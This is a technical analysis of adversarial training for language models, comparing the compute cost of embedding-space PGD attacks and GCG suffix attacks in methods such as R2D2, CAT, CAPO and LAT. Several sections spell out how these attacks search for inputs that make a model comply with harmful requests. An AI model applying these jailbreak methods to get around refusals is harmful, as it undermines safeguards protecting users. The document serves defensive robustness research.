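# Compute Cost and Inner-Attack Strength in Continuous Adversarial Training of Language Models

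## What adversarial training is and what its inner attack does

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model resist inputs designed to make it fail. An attack searches for changes to an input that cause the model to make a mistake, and the training procedure then adjusts the model to behave correctly on the changed input. These two steps alternate over hundreds or thousands of rounds. Researchers developed the method largely on image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. They have since applied it to large language models, where the mistake is usually complying with a harmful request. Developers train these models to refuse such requests, but attackers can often get past the refusal, or "jailbreak" the model, by rewording the request or adding a string of odd characters to it.

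Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the mathematical form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y is the correct output, and D is the distribution that supplies the examples. θ is the model's weights, which training adjusts, and L is the loss, which grows as the model does worse. The perturbation δ is the change that the attack makes, and S is the set of changes it may make, for example every change no larger than a radius ε. For each example, the inner attack searches for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, which is the maximum in the formula. The outer update then adjusts the weights to make this worst loss as small as possible on average, which is the minimum.

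This form is appealing because it guarantees that no allowed perturbation can fool the model if the worst loss is small. But the guarantee depends on the true maximum, and Mądry and colleagues point out that one can never be certain an attack has found the most damaging input. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, set out the same kind of objective for language models and add that in practice an attack only approximates the inner maximum. The inner gap is the difference between the highest loss reachable within the radius and the loss the attack reached. The central question about low-compute adversarial training is how large this gap is and how much computation it takes to shrink it.

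### Tokens, embeddings and passes

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The language model uses this number to look up the token's embedding, a list of numbers stored in a table called the embedding matrix. After this step, the model works only with lists of numbers. Its layers transform the embeddings step by step into new lists, called hidden states, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next.

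*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) expresses the probability of an answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product. It is close to 0 when the model is nearly certain to give the answer, about 0.7 when the chance is one in two, and about 6.9 when the chance is one in a thousand.

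A forward pass runs the model from embeddings to probabilities. A backward pass goes through the same computation in reverse to produce the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each number in the computation changed slightly. Ordinary training uses the gradient to update the weights, whereas an attack on the input keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to change the embeddings.

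### One PGD step in embedding space

Embeddings are numbers, so an attack can change them by any amount. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, attacked the embeddings of openly released models. They froze the weights, appended extra vectors to the prompt, and adjusted those vectors step by step until an affirmative answer to a harmful request became likely. They set no limit on the size of the change because they wanted to elicit the worst behaviour they could.

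Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, brought this kind of attack into the training loop and did set a limit. Their attack keeps the prompt's tokens and adds a perturbation to the embedding of each one, no longer than ε. The search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, and a single step of it looks like this:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\log f_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

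The term f(ŷ | x + δ) is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer ŷ to the perturbed prompt. A forward pass computes that probability, and a backward pass computes its gradient. Using only the sign of the gradient, the attack then moves each coordinate by a fixed step size α in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely. Schwinn and colleagues tried four variants of gradient descent and found this variant the most stable. Finally, the projection Π shrinks any perturbation longer than ε back to the edge of the allowed ball.

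Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates, with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.04. The perturbation starts at (0, 0), where the gradient is (0.8, −0.3). The step moves it to (0.04, −0.04). Its length is now about 0.057, which exceeds ε, so the projection scales it down to roughly (0.035, −0.035). The next step starts from there with a fresh gradient. A real embedding has thousands of coordinates, but the procedure is the same.

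Each PGD step takes about as much compute as one forward pass and one backward pass, because moving and shrinking a vector adds almost no compute beyond running the model. Xhonneux and colleagues take ten steps before each weight update, which makes twenty passes per harmful prompt.

*MIXAT* (2025), a paper on mixing text attacks with embedding attacks, notes that a perturbed embedding will generally match no token in the vocabulary. A user therefore could not type it, which raises the question of why training on such inputs should protect a model against real ones. Fu and Wang (2026) start from this question in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, and observe that one kind of training data consists of sequences of vectors and the other of sequences of token numbers.

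Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same search to the network's hidden states. Stephen Casper and colleagues used it in early 2024 to defend language models against hidden triggers and unforeseen attacks. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) then aimed the attack at specific harmful outputs. They settled on perturbing four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each.

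### One GCG step in token space

An attacker who can only send text has a harder search. Tokens are discrete, so the attack cannot make a small change in a good direction. The best-known way around this is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced. It appends a suffix to the harmful request and improves the suffix one token at a time. In their setup, the suffix has twenty tokens, and one step goes as follows.

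1. A forward and a backward pass on the current prompt give a gradient for each of the twenty positions. It has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry estimates how the loss would change if that token stood in that position.
2. At each position GCG keeps the 256 tokens with the best estimates. That leaves 5,120 possible single swaps.
3. From these it draws 512 at random and writes out 512 complete prompts, each differing from the current one in a single token.
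4. It runs a forward pass on every one of the 512, compares their actual losses, and keeps the prompt with the lowest.

The fourth stage uses most of the compute. It is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while replacing a token is a large jump in embedding space. The gradient estimates can narrow down the candidate replacements but are too rough to identify the best one. Each step therefore takes 514 passes (513 forward and one backward), compared with two for a step of PGD.

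Adding up passes this way treats forward and backward passes as equal, although a backward pass takes more compute. For GCG this hardly matters. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how much compute attacks use, weighted the backward pass at two, three and four times a forward pass. For large models, this changed the compute for a GCG step by only about 1%, even with just 128 candidates to score. The weighting matters much more for PGD, because half the passes in a PGD step are backward passes.

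Zou and colleagues ran the attack for 500 steps, or about 257,000 passes for one suffix. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report that this takes twenty minutes per test case for a model with seven billion weights on an A100, a common data-centre GPU. That is too slow to repeat at every update, so their training method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training. At each update it draws eight of them, improves each by five GCG steps against the current model, and trains on the results. To keep the pool varied, it resets a fifth of the prompts every fifty updates. Five GCG steps still take 2,570 passes per prompt, and avoiding them is the main source of the 299-fold saving that Xhonneux and colleagues report for their own method.

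### What the training loss rewards

An image classifier has one correct label, and the outer update only has to make that label more likely. A language model can comply with a harmful request in endless ways, and it can also become useless by refusing everything. Mazeika and colleagues dealt with this by adding three losses together, and most later methods have kept the arrangement. In the version that Xhonneux and colleagues use it reads:

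$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat{y})\in\mathcal{D}}\big[\underbrace{-\log f_{\theta}(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} + \underbrace{\log f_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_u}\big[\underbrace{-\log f_{\theta}(y\mid x)}_{\text{utility}}\big]$$

In the first bracket, x is a harmful prompt, y a safe answer and ŷ a harmful one. The toward loss raises the likelihood of the safe answer, which in these experiments is always the sentence "Sorry, I can't do that." The away loss lowers the likelihood of the harmful answer. The utility loss is computed on a separate set of ordinary, unattacked conversations and keeps the model answering normal questions. Xhonneux and colleagues use seven of these ordinary examples for every harmful one. They report that R2D2's designers found that the model could end up refusing every prompt without the utility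 loss.

The two groups define the away loss differently. R2D2 minimises −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer. This loss flattens out near zero once the answer is improbable, so it has little further effect. The version above minimises log p, which has no lower bound, so training keeps pushing the probability down even when the answer is already improbable. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's version in their own setting and got a considerably worse balance of robustness and usefulness. With log p, the away loss tended to dominate training and the model stopped answering harmless requests, so they clamp both the toward and the away loss at a threshold.

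CAT combines this loss with the embedding attack. The paper also introduces CAPO, which trains the model to prefer the safe answer to the harmful one by a set margin, measured relative to the original model. This comparison keeps the trained model's behaviour close to the original's, so CAPO needs no utility data.

The attack in the formula of Mądry and colleagues is untargeted, meaning that it raises the loss on the correct answer without aiming for a particular wrong one. R2D2, CAT and CAPO instead use targeted attacks, which raise the likelihood of one harmful answer written in advance. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two kinds for LAT and found that models trained against the untargeted attack resisted some jailbreaks about as well as models trained against the targeted one, but were much less robust to others.

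The targeted inner attack raises the probability of ŷ, while the outer update lowers a sum that also contains the toward loss. Because their objectives differ, even a perfect inner attack would not find the input with the highest training loss. Xhonneux and colleagues mention a possible remedy, a second attack aimed at making the refusal less likely, but leave it for future work because of the extra compute.

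A stronger attack also can't make up for a narrow training signal. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues forced a model trained with another adversarial training method to begin its answer with a few compliant words, its refusal rate fell sharply. Training on a fixed refusal teaches the model how to begin an answer but gives no direct signal about what to do in the middle of a harmful one. This shortcoming comes from the outer update, so more attack steps would not fix it.

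### What more attack steps cost and what they buy

The computation needed for the inner attack grows almost in proportion to the number of attack steps, K. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight PGD steps take up about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. On that estimate, going from eight steps to four would save about a third of the total. Embedding attacks need much less computation than GCG, but the attack still accounts for the largest share of computation in continuous adversarial training.

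There is some reason to spend the extra compute on more inner-attack steps. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model is processing), reports a small test on a Llama model with eight billion weights. The inner attack adjusted ten added embedding vectors, placed in one of three positions in the input, for either five or ten steps. In all three positions, training with ten steps gave a lower attack success rate, the share of attacked prompts on which the attack works. The test compared only two numbers of steps, so it doesn't show where the gain would level off.

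The loss should level off at some point as the inner attack takes more steps. On image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss rose quickly under projected gradient descent (PGD) and flattened after a small number of steps. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around single images and reached nearly the same loss each time, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. If embedding space behaves the same way, the first few steps provide most of the benefit.

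If the inner attack takes too few steps, the training loss becomes an unreliable measure of robustness, because it falls both when the model becomes robust and when the attack is too weak. The model may even change in a way that defeats the short attack but leaves it vulnerable to a longer one. The most extreme example in image models is catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly collapses during single-step training.

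Several kinds of evidence bear on how many steps, K, the inner attack should take. Counting model passes measures the work an algorithm requires on any hardware, but ignores how many passes a GPU can run in parallel. Measured GPU hours account for parallelism, but also depend on the particular GPU and code. Theory can bound the error that stopping the attack early introduces into the outer update, under assumptions that real language models may not meet. Image classifiers need little enough compute that researchers can train them with many values of K and test them hard afterwards, which shows what failures to look for in language models but not whether they occur there. Experiments that vary K on language models address the question directly, and studies of reused or approximated attacks show whether training can use a strong perturbation without computing every step. Only tests with attacks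 stronger than the training attack can reveal that a model's low loss came from a weak attack, and a model that passes them may still have weaknesses they missed.

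## Counting model passes: where the 299-fold saving comes from

Xhonneux and colleagues write that CAT and CAPO need at least 299 times less compute than R2D2. They used each training run's settings to calculate how many forward and backward passes it would take, then divided R2D2's total by the total for their own method. The paper includes the formulas and settings, so anyone can redo the calculation. Most of the saving comes from replacing GCG with PGD, but the ratio also depends on how many harmful prompts each run attacked, and the settings that Xhonneux and colleagues assume for R2D2 differ from the ones its designers published.

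### The passes for one attacked prompt

For each attacked prompt, R2D2's five GCG steps take 5 × 513 = 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, or 2,570 in all. CAT and CAPO each use ten PGD steps, which take 20 passes, so R2D2's attack takes 128.5 times as many.

Running fewer GCG steps would not close the gap, because even one step takes about 26 times as many passes as the whole ten-step embedding attack. With five steps, R2D2 would match CAT's 20 passes only if it tried two candidates per step instead of 512.

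### The passes for a whole run

After the attack comes the outer update, which needs passes of its own. The toward loss and the away loss pair the same attacked prompt with two different answers, so each harmful example requires the model to process two sequences. Each utility example requires one. Let b_adv be the number of harmful examples in an update, b_ut the number of utility examples, and K the number of attack steps. Every sequence and every attack step needs a forward and a backward pass, so one update with an embedding attack takes

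$$2\,(b_{ut} + 2\,b_{adv} + K\,b_{adv})$$

passes. For R2D2, the attack term 2K·b_adv becomes 2,570·b_adv and the rest stays the same. Multiplying by the number of updates gives the total for the run.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility examples per update | 224 | 54 | 0 |
| Harmful examples per update | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Attack passes per update | 82,240 | 160 | 1,280 |
| Other passes per update | 576 | 140 | 256 |
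| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| R2D2's total divided by this total | 1 | 708 | 299.5 |

The 299-fold saving is R2D2's total number of model passes divided by CAPO's. Dividing by CAT's total instead gives about 708. Xhonneux and colleagues report only the smaller ratio and apply it to both methods, so by their own count it understates CAT's saving.

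CAPO needs more than twice as many passes as CAT, even though both use the same ten-step attack. CAPO has no utility data, so all 64 examples in its batch are harmful and the attack runs on each one. It also trains for 20 epochs, while CAT usually trains for five. For the Llama 2 model, Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAT for only two epochs. At the same number of updates per epoch, that run would take about 94,000 passes, roughly 1,770 times fewer than R2D2.

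Xhonneux and colleagues use 54 utility examples per batch in their formula for the CAT total, but the number should be 56, because their batches of 64 have seven utility examples for every harmful one. Correcting this raises the total to 237,120 passes and lowers the ratio from 708 to about 699.

### How much of the ratio the attack explains

The ratio is 128.5 per prompt but 299 or 708 per run because the runs attacked different numbers of prompts. R2D2 attacked 32 prompts in each of 2,000 updates, or 64,000 in total, counting repeats. CAPO attacked 23,040, or 2.8 times fewer, and CAT attacked 6,240, or 10.3 times fewer. Multiplying 128.5 by these factors gives about 357 for CAPO and 1,318 for CAT. Including the passes for the outer update lowers these ratios to 299 and 708, because those passes make up a far larger part of the CAPO and CAT totals than of R2D2's.

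If CAPO kept its batch size and 360 updates but used R2D2's five GCG steps, each update would take 164,736 passes instead of 1,536, or 107 times as many. The same swap in CAT would multiply the passes by 69. These ratios are better estimates of what a developer saves by attacking embeddings instead of text, because they exclude the savings from shorter training.

Part of the difference in training length may be unrelated to the attack. Mazeika and colleagues started R2D2 from the base version of Mistral 7B, which had only learned to predict text, so their run had to teach the model to follow instructions as well as to refuse. Xhonneux and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions.

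The R2D2 settings are also uncertain. Xhonneux and colleagues took the batch sizes from the instructions in R2D2's code repository, and they count 2,000 updates. Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates, each improving eight attack prompts. They trained on a machine with eight GPUs and don't specify whether they mean eight prompts in total or per GPU. The table below redoes the count for each reading, with 224 utility examples in every case.

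| Settings for R2D2 | Prompts attacked per update | Updates | Total passes | Ratio to CAPO | Ratio to CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Xhonneux and colleagues assume | 32 | 2,000 | 165.6 million | 299 | 708 |
| As Mazeika and colleagues report, eight prompts in total | 8 | 500 | 10.5 million | 19 | 45 |
| As Mazeika and colleagues report, eight prompts per GPU | 64 | 500 | 82.6 million | 149 | 353 |

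The reported running times fit eight prompts per GPU best. Mazeika and colleagues report that a GCG attack takes 20 minutes on one A100, or 2.4 seconds per step if the attack has the usual 500 steps. At that speed, 64 prompts per update (eight per GPU) would take about 107 GPU hours, close to the 128 that the training run used. Eight prompts in total would take only 13 GPU hours, and the settings that Xhonneux and colleagues assume would take 213. This check is rough because the speed of a GCG step depends on the code and the prompt, but it suggests that R2D2 needed about half as many passes as Xhonneux and colleagues counted, and that the true ratio to CAPO is nearer 150 than 300.

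### What each attack step adds

The formula also shows how much a developer would save by taking fewer attack steps. The attack accounts for 53% of CAT's passes, 83% of CAPO's, and over 99% of R2D2's. For eight-step latent adversarial training, He and colleagues estimate a share of about two-thirds, which is between those of CAT and CAPO. The table shows the passes per update for different values of K, using the batch sizes from Xhonneux and colleagues' count.

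| Attack steps (K) | CAT: passes per update | CAT: attack's share | CAPO: passes per update | CAPO: attack's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 0% | 256 | 0% |
| 1 | 156 | 10% | 384 | 33% |
| 2 | 172 | 19% | 512 | 50% |
| 5 | 220 | 36% | 896 | 71% |
| 10 | 300 | 53% | 1,536 | 83% |
| 20 | 460 | 70% | 2,816 | 91% |

Cutting the attack from ten steps to one reduces the number of model passes by a factor of about 1.9 for CAT and exactly 4 for CAPO. The factor is smaller for CAT because most of its remaining passes process ordinary conversations, which the attack does not modify. In general, with r utility examples for each harmful one, cutting K steps to one reduces the passes by a factor of (r + 2 + K)/(r + 3), which shrinks as a method uses more utility data.

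By the same arithmetic, doubling the number of attack steps K from ten to twenty adds 53% to CAT's passes, compared with 83% for CAPO. A developer who uses CAT and doubts that ten steps are enough can therefore add more with a fairly modest increase in compute.

In Xhonneux and colleagues' formula, ten attack steps multiply the number of passes by 2.1 for CAT and by 6 for CAPO, compared with training without an attack. Six is the most that the formula allows for ten steps, whatever the batch contains, because each harmful example already needs two forward and two backward passes for the outer update. Xhonneux and colleagues motivate their test of one-step training with CAPO by writing that ten steps lengthen training "by an order of magnitude", but their formula doesn't support this.

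A tenfold increase would be about right for an image classifier, because the outer update needs one forward and one backward pass per image. A K-step attack therefore multiplies the work by K + 1, or 11 for ten steps. The remark is about training time, so it could still be true on a particular GPU if attack passes ran more slowly than the others, but the pass count gives no reason to expect that.

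### How R2D2 already saves passes

The ratio also depends on its baseline, R2D2, which needs far fewer passes than plain GCG. R2D2 runs five steps per prompt instead of the 500 that Zou and colleagues ran, which cuts the passes for each attack from about 257,000 to 2,570. Xhonneux and colleagues write that GCG needs 2,570 model evaluations "with default settings", but that figure is for R2D2's five steps. Their introduction gives the right scale for a single GCG attack, hundreds of thousands of evaluations.

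Running a fresh 500-step attack on every prompt would make adversarial training impractical. If R2D2 had done this for the 64,000 attacked prompts that Xhonneux and colleagues count, the attacks alone would have taken over 16 billion passes, about 30,000 times CAPO's total and 70,000 times CAT's. At 20 minutes per attack, a single A100 would need almost two and a half years.

Mazeika and colleagues could stop after five GCG steps per update because each attack resumes from a prompt saved in a pool of 180. A prompt therefore accumulates more steps the more often training draws it. They reset a fifth of the pool every 50 updates, so if training lasts long enough, a prompt goes about 250 updates between resets on average.

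The strength of the accumulated attacks depends on the same uncertain setting as the total. If each update draws eight prompts in all, an average prompt gets about 11 GCG steps between resets and 56 over its lifetime. If each update draws 64 from one shared pool, an average prompt gets about 440 steps over its lifetime, close to a full GCG run. These steps are less effective than 440 steps against a fixed model, because the weights change between them and a suffix that worked earlier may have stopped working. But they still make R2D2's inner attack stronger than "five steps" suggests.

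In the R2D2 algorithm that Mazeika and colleagues published, every update draws prompts from the pool and attacks them against the current weights. Later papers describe R2D2 in ways that would change the count. He and colleagues treat the pool as generated before training begins. Xhonneux and colleagues write that R2D2 updates the attack only once every several training steps, but their formula for R2D2 includes GCG steps at every update, as the published algorithm does.

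CAT and CAPO use no such shortcut and run a new ten-step attack at every update. Xhonneux and colleagues write that embedding attacks are efficient enough to do without extra tricks. The 299-fold saving is therefore measured against a GCG method that already uses shortcuts to greatly reduce its computation.

### What a pass count leaves out

The work in a pass varies, and sequence length is one important reason. A pass over 256 tokens takes about twice as much arithmetic as a pass over 128. Xhonneux and colleagues cut sequences off at 256 tokens for CAT and 128 for CAPO. They measured 3.2 seconds per update on an A100 for both methods, although the formula gives CAPO five times as many passes. CAPO's shorter limit could explain a factor of two, which leaves most of the difference unexplained.

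Sequence length can also change the attack's share of the compute. Suppose CAT's ordinary conversations fill all 256 tokens, while its harmful examples take only 64 because their answers are short. Counted in tokens, the attack would then make up about 26% of the compute instead of 53%, and going from ten steps to one would reduce training compute by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.9. If the code pads every sequence in a batch to the same length, the original figures hold.

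All 512 GCG candidates begin with the same text and differ only in the suffix, so a program can shorten the passes by processing the shared beginning once and reusing the result. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) allows for this reuse and estimates that a GCG step on a Llama model with eight billion weights processes only about 43 tokens per pass. PGD on the embeddings of the whole prompt can't reuse work this way because it changes the prompt from the first token onwards.

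The count also gives forward and backward passes equal weight. Counting a backward pass as twice the work of a forward pass, as *Risk Under Pressure* does, lowers the ratio of R2D2 to CAPO from 299 to about 201 and the ratio of R2D2 to CAT from 708 to about 474.

That weighting probably overstates the compute that embedding attacks need. In each layer, a full backward pass computes one gradient for the layer's input and another for its weights, and each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. An attack doesn't change the weights, so it can skip their gradients. He et al. therefore count an attack's backward pass the same as a forward pass and count only weight updates at the higher rate. Under that rule, the ratio to CAPO is about 277, so Xhonneux et al.'s equal weighting makes little difference.

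Passes also differ in memory use. A forward pass that leads to a backward pass has to keep the intermediate results of every layer, whereas GCG's candidate passes only have to produce a loss and can discard those results along the way. A GPU can therefore fit many more candidate passes into memory at once.

Xhonneux and colleagues also reduced the size of the weight update by using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. They stored the frozen weights in four bits each to save memory. A pass through such a model takes a different amount of work than a pass at full precision, but the count doesn't adjust for this or for the size of the model. The CAPO settings in the paper are for Gemma and Phi-3-mini, which have about 2 billion and 3.8 billion weights, while R2D2 trained a model with 7 billion. A forward pass through the smaller models takes less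 arithmetic, so for those runs the real gap in compute is wider than the ratio of passes.

CAPO's total leaves out the passes through the original model. The loss compares the trained model with the original, so the original must also be run on both the safe and the harmful answer. Its outputs can be computed once and stored, because its weights never change and its prompts are not perturbed. This would take about 2,300 passes, less than half a percent of CAPO's total. Recomputing the outputs at every update would add 128 forward passes each time and lower the ratio to R2D2 to about 276.

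The largest omission from the pass count is parallelism. The ten steps of the PGD embedding attack have to run in order, because each starts from the perturbation the last one produced. With a forward and a backward pass per step, the attack takes 20 rounds of computation. GCG's 512 candidates don't depend on each other, so a large enough GPU could score them all at once. A GCG step would then take three rounds: a forward pass, a backward pass, and one batch of candidates. Five steps would take 15 rounds, fewer than the PGD attack.

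No real GPU comes close to this when attacking many prompts, since 32 prompts with 512 candidates each make 16,384 sequences per step. But a GPU does process sequences faster in large batches than one by one, and a pass count leaves out this advantage for GCG. Sheshadri and colleagues counted passes for their own runs in the same way, explicitly ignoring parallelism. Taking refusal training without attacks as 1, they put R2D2 at 6,558 and both embedding-space training and their latent-space variant at 9. By this count, R2D2 needs about 729 times as much compute as either of the other two, close to the 708 for CAT, but they observed only about a 36-fold saving in GPU hours.

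## Measured GPU hours, arithmetic operations and money

A GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour. Measured GPU hours include factors that a pass count leaves out, such as batching, sequence length and idle time. Developers can also convert GPU hours directly into money. By this measure, embedding attacks reduce compute by a factor of somewhere between ten and forty, not several hundred.

Sheshadri and colleagues observed the 36-fold reduction in GPU hours on a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights. R2D2 ran on eight GPUs and the latent-space method on one, and every run finished in under 12 hours. R2D2 therefore used less than 96 GPU hours, and the latent-space method, which used a 36th as many, less than about 2.7. R2D2 made 729 times as many passes, so its average pass took about a twentieth as much GPU time.

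### What whole training runs cost

*MIXAT* introduces a method, MixAT, that rewords some of the harmful requests and then runs an embedding attack on the reworded text. The paper gives running times and prices for several methods on four models. The prices work out to about $1.50 per hour for an A100 and $5 per hour for an H200, a newer GPU with more memory.

| Method | Zephyr, 7 billion weights | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | Qwen 2.5, 32 billion |
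|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 128 A100 hours, $192 | – | – | – |
| CAT | 13.3 A100 hours, $20 | 21.5 A100 hours, $32 | 11.3 H200 hours, $57 | 22.7 H200 hours, $113 |
| LAT | 1.7 H200 hours, $8 | 1.4 H200 hours, $7 | 2.3 H200 hours, $11 | – |
| MixAT | 2.1 H200 hours, $11 | 1.7 H200 hours, $8 | 6 H200 hours, $30 | 10.5 H200 hours, $53 |
| MixAT with GCG | 16 H200 hours, $80 | 12.8 H200 hours, $64 | 48.5 H200 hours, $243 | – |

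On Zephyr, R2D2 took 9.6 times as many A100 hours as CAT and cost 9.6 times as much. The ratio compares figures from separate experiments. The R2D2 figures come from Mazeika and colleagues, who used their own code and a different starting model, while the *MIXAT* team timed CAT on its own machines.

The number of updates affects these prices as much as the attack does. MixAT costs less than CAT on every model because it trains for 300 updates and CAT for 760. Each MixAT update takes longer, at about 96 GPU seconds on Zephyr against 63 for CAT when both ran on A100s. LAT also costs little because it trains for only 100 updates. Cutting updates from 760 to 300 reduces compute by a factor of 2.5, while cutting CAT's attack from ten steps to one would reduce its passes by a factor of about 1.9.

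The choice of GPU also changes the measured hours and cost. Training MixAT on Llama 3 took 14.5 A100 hours ($22) or 1.7 H200 hours ($8). An H200's peak speed is only about three times that of an A100, so speed alone can't explain the nearly nine-fold difference in hours. The run needed 57 GB of memory and each A100 had 40 GB, so the team used three. GPUs that share one model often sit idle while they wait for each other. On Zephyr, the H200 needed 3.8 times fewer hours, which is close to the difference in speed. Idle hardware therefore probably explains little of the ten-fold ratio between R2D2 and CAT.

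### Why a pass in R2D2 takes so little GPU time

R2D2's running time is most consistent with 500 updates that each attacked 64 prompts, or eight per GPU. In that case, it made 82.6 million passes in 128 GPU hours, or one every 5.6 milliseconds of GPU time. CAT made 760 updates of 300 passes each, for a total of 228,000 passes in 13.3 GPU hours, or one every 210 milliseconds. Each CAT pass therefore took about 38 times as long, so R2D2 used only about ten times as many GPU hours as CAT despite making about 360 times as many passes.

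Almost all of R2D2's passes score GCG candidates, which a GPU can process in large batches. CAT's attack steps run sequentially on only eight harmful prompts per update, a small batch for a modern GPU. Storing the frozen weights in four bits slows the attack further, because the GPU must convert them to higher precision before multiplying.

Some of CAT's GPU time is therefore overhead that better code or larger batches could remove. Because the pass count excludes this overhead, it is closer to the savings embedding attacks could achieve with ideal code than to their savings in practice.

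### The timing of a single update

Xhonneux and colleagues also timed one weight update of each method on one A100 with a seven-billion-weight Mistral model. R2D2 took 1,567.8 seconds, 490 times as long as CAT and CAPO, which took 3.2 seconds each. This time ratio is larger than the ratio of passes per update (276 for CAT and 54 for CAPO), whereas in every other timing it is well below the ratio of passes.

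The R2D2 timing is hard to reconcile with the original run. Xhonneux and colleagues assume 2,000 updates, which at 1,567.8 seconds each would take 871 A100 hours, 6.8 times the 128 that Mazeika and colleagues report. The assumed settings account for a factor of about 1.7, because they imply 64,000 attacked prompts, which would take about 213 A100 hours at Mazeika and colleagues' speed of 2.4 seconds per GCG step. The rest comes from slower GCG steps. Each update contains 160 steps (32 prompts with five steps each), so each step took 9.8 seconds in Xhonneux and colleagues' timing.

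The 3.2 seconds per update for CAT and CAPO looks too short. At that speed, CAT's 780 updates would take 42 minutes, whereas the *MIXAT* team needed 13.3 GPU hours for 760. CAPO's identical time is also doubtful, because CAPO makes many more passes per update and the paper reports no CAPO model based on Mistral.

A rough calculation suggests that 3.2 seconds is too short for CAPO's 1,536 passes. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight per token, and an attack's backward pass takes about the same. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second at the precision normally used for training. It could complete the passes in that time only if the sequences averaged no more than about 46 tokens, and real programs rarely reach even half of a GPU's peak speed. The most likely explanation is that the timing covers only part of a batch. Until someone repeats the measurement,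 the 490-fold ratio is weak evidence of how much compute either method needs.

### Arithmetic operations per training step

Counting arithmetic operations removes the effect of the hardware. He and colleagues did this for models that classify text, for example by sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Let N be the number of weights and T the number of tokens in a text. They count 2NT operations for a forward pass, another 2NT for a backward pass that stops at the perturbation, and 4NT for a backward pass that also computes gradients for the weights. Their estimate for one step of CAT with K attack steps is

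$$C_{\text{CAT}} \approx (4K + 8)\,N\,T$$

The first term covers the attack, and the second covers the update on a clean and an attacked copy of the text. With ten attack steps, 7.5 billion weights and 512 tokens, the formula gives about 184 trillion operations, 83% of them from the attack. With one attack step, it gives 46 trillion, a quarter as many.

LAT's backward passes are shorter because they can stop at the layer the attack perturbs. For Llama 3.1 this is layer 4 of 32, so each attack step backpropagates through about 84% of the model. Eight attack steps take 29.5NT of the training step's 43.5NT operations, which matches the two-thirds share that He and colleagues report.

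| Model | R2D2 (trillions of operations) | CAT | LAT | R2D2 ÷ CAT | R2D2 ÷ LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 3,750.4 | 184.5 | 167.0 | 20.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 331.2 | 75.9 | 66.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 161.7 | 32.2 | 28.6 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

These ratios are far below 299, mainly because He and colleagues used a version of R2D2 that needs less compute. It scores 128 candidates per GCG step instead of 512. It also works in rounds. Each round attacks 200 texts, adds the successful attacks to a pool, and then trains for 200 updates on examples drawn mostly from that pool. With eight examples per update, a round trains on 1,600 examples, so the compute for each attack is spread over eight of them.

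The ratio is four to five times larger for Llama than for the two smaller models, although it shouldn't depend on model size, because N appears in both counts and cancels out. He et al. halved the batch on Llama to keep its accuracy from collapsing, which spreads each attack over half as many training examples and explains a factor of two. The other published settings don't explain the rest. Qwen trained for the most rounds, and later rounds search for longer, so its ratio should have been the largest per training example among runs with the same batch size.

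The count also compares methods that reach different levels of robustness. On the film reviews, a ten-step GCG attack succeeded against 58% of examples on the Llama model trained with R2D2, compared with 8% for CAT and 2% for LAT. On a password-checking task with Pythia, the attack succeeded on only 4% of examples after R2D2 but 88% after LAT. He and colleagues suggest that the added text there was about as long as the prompt, and that training in latent space transfers poorly to such attacks.

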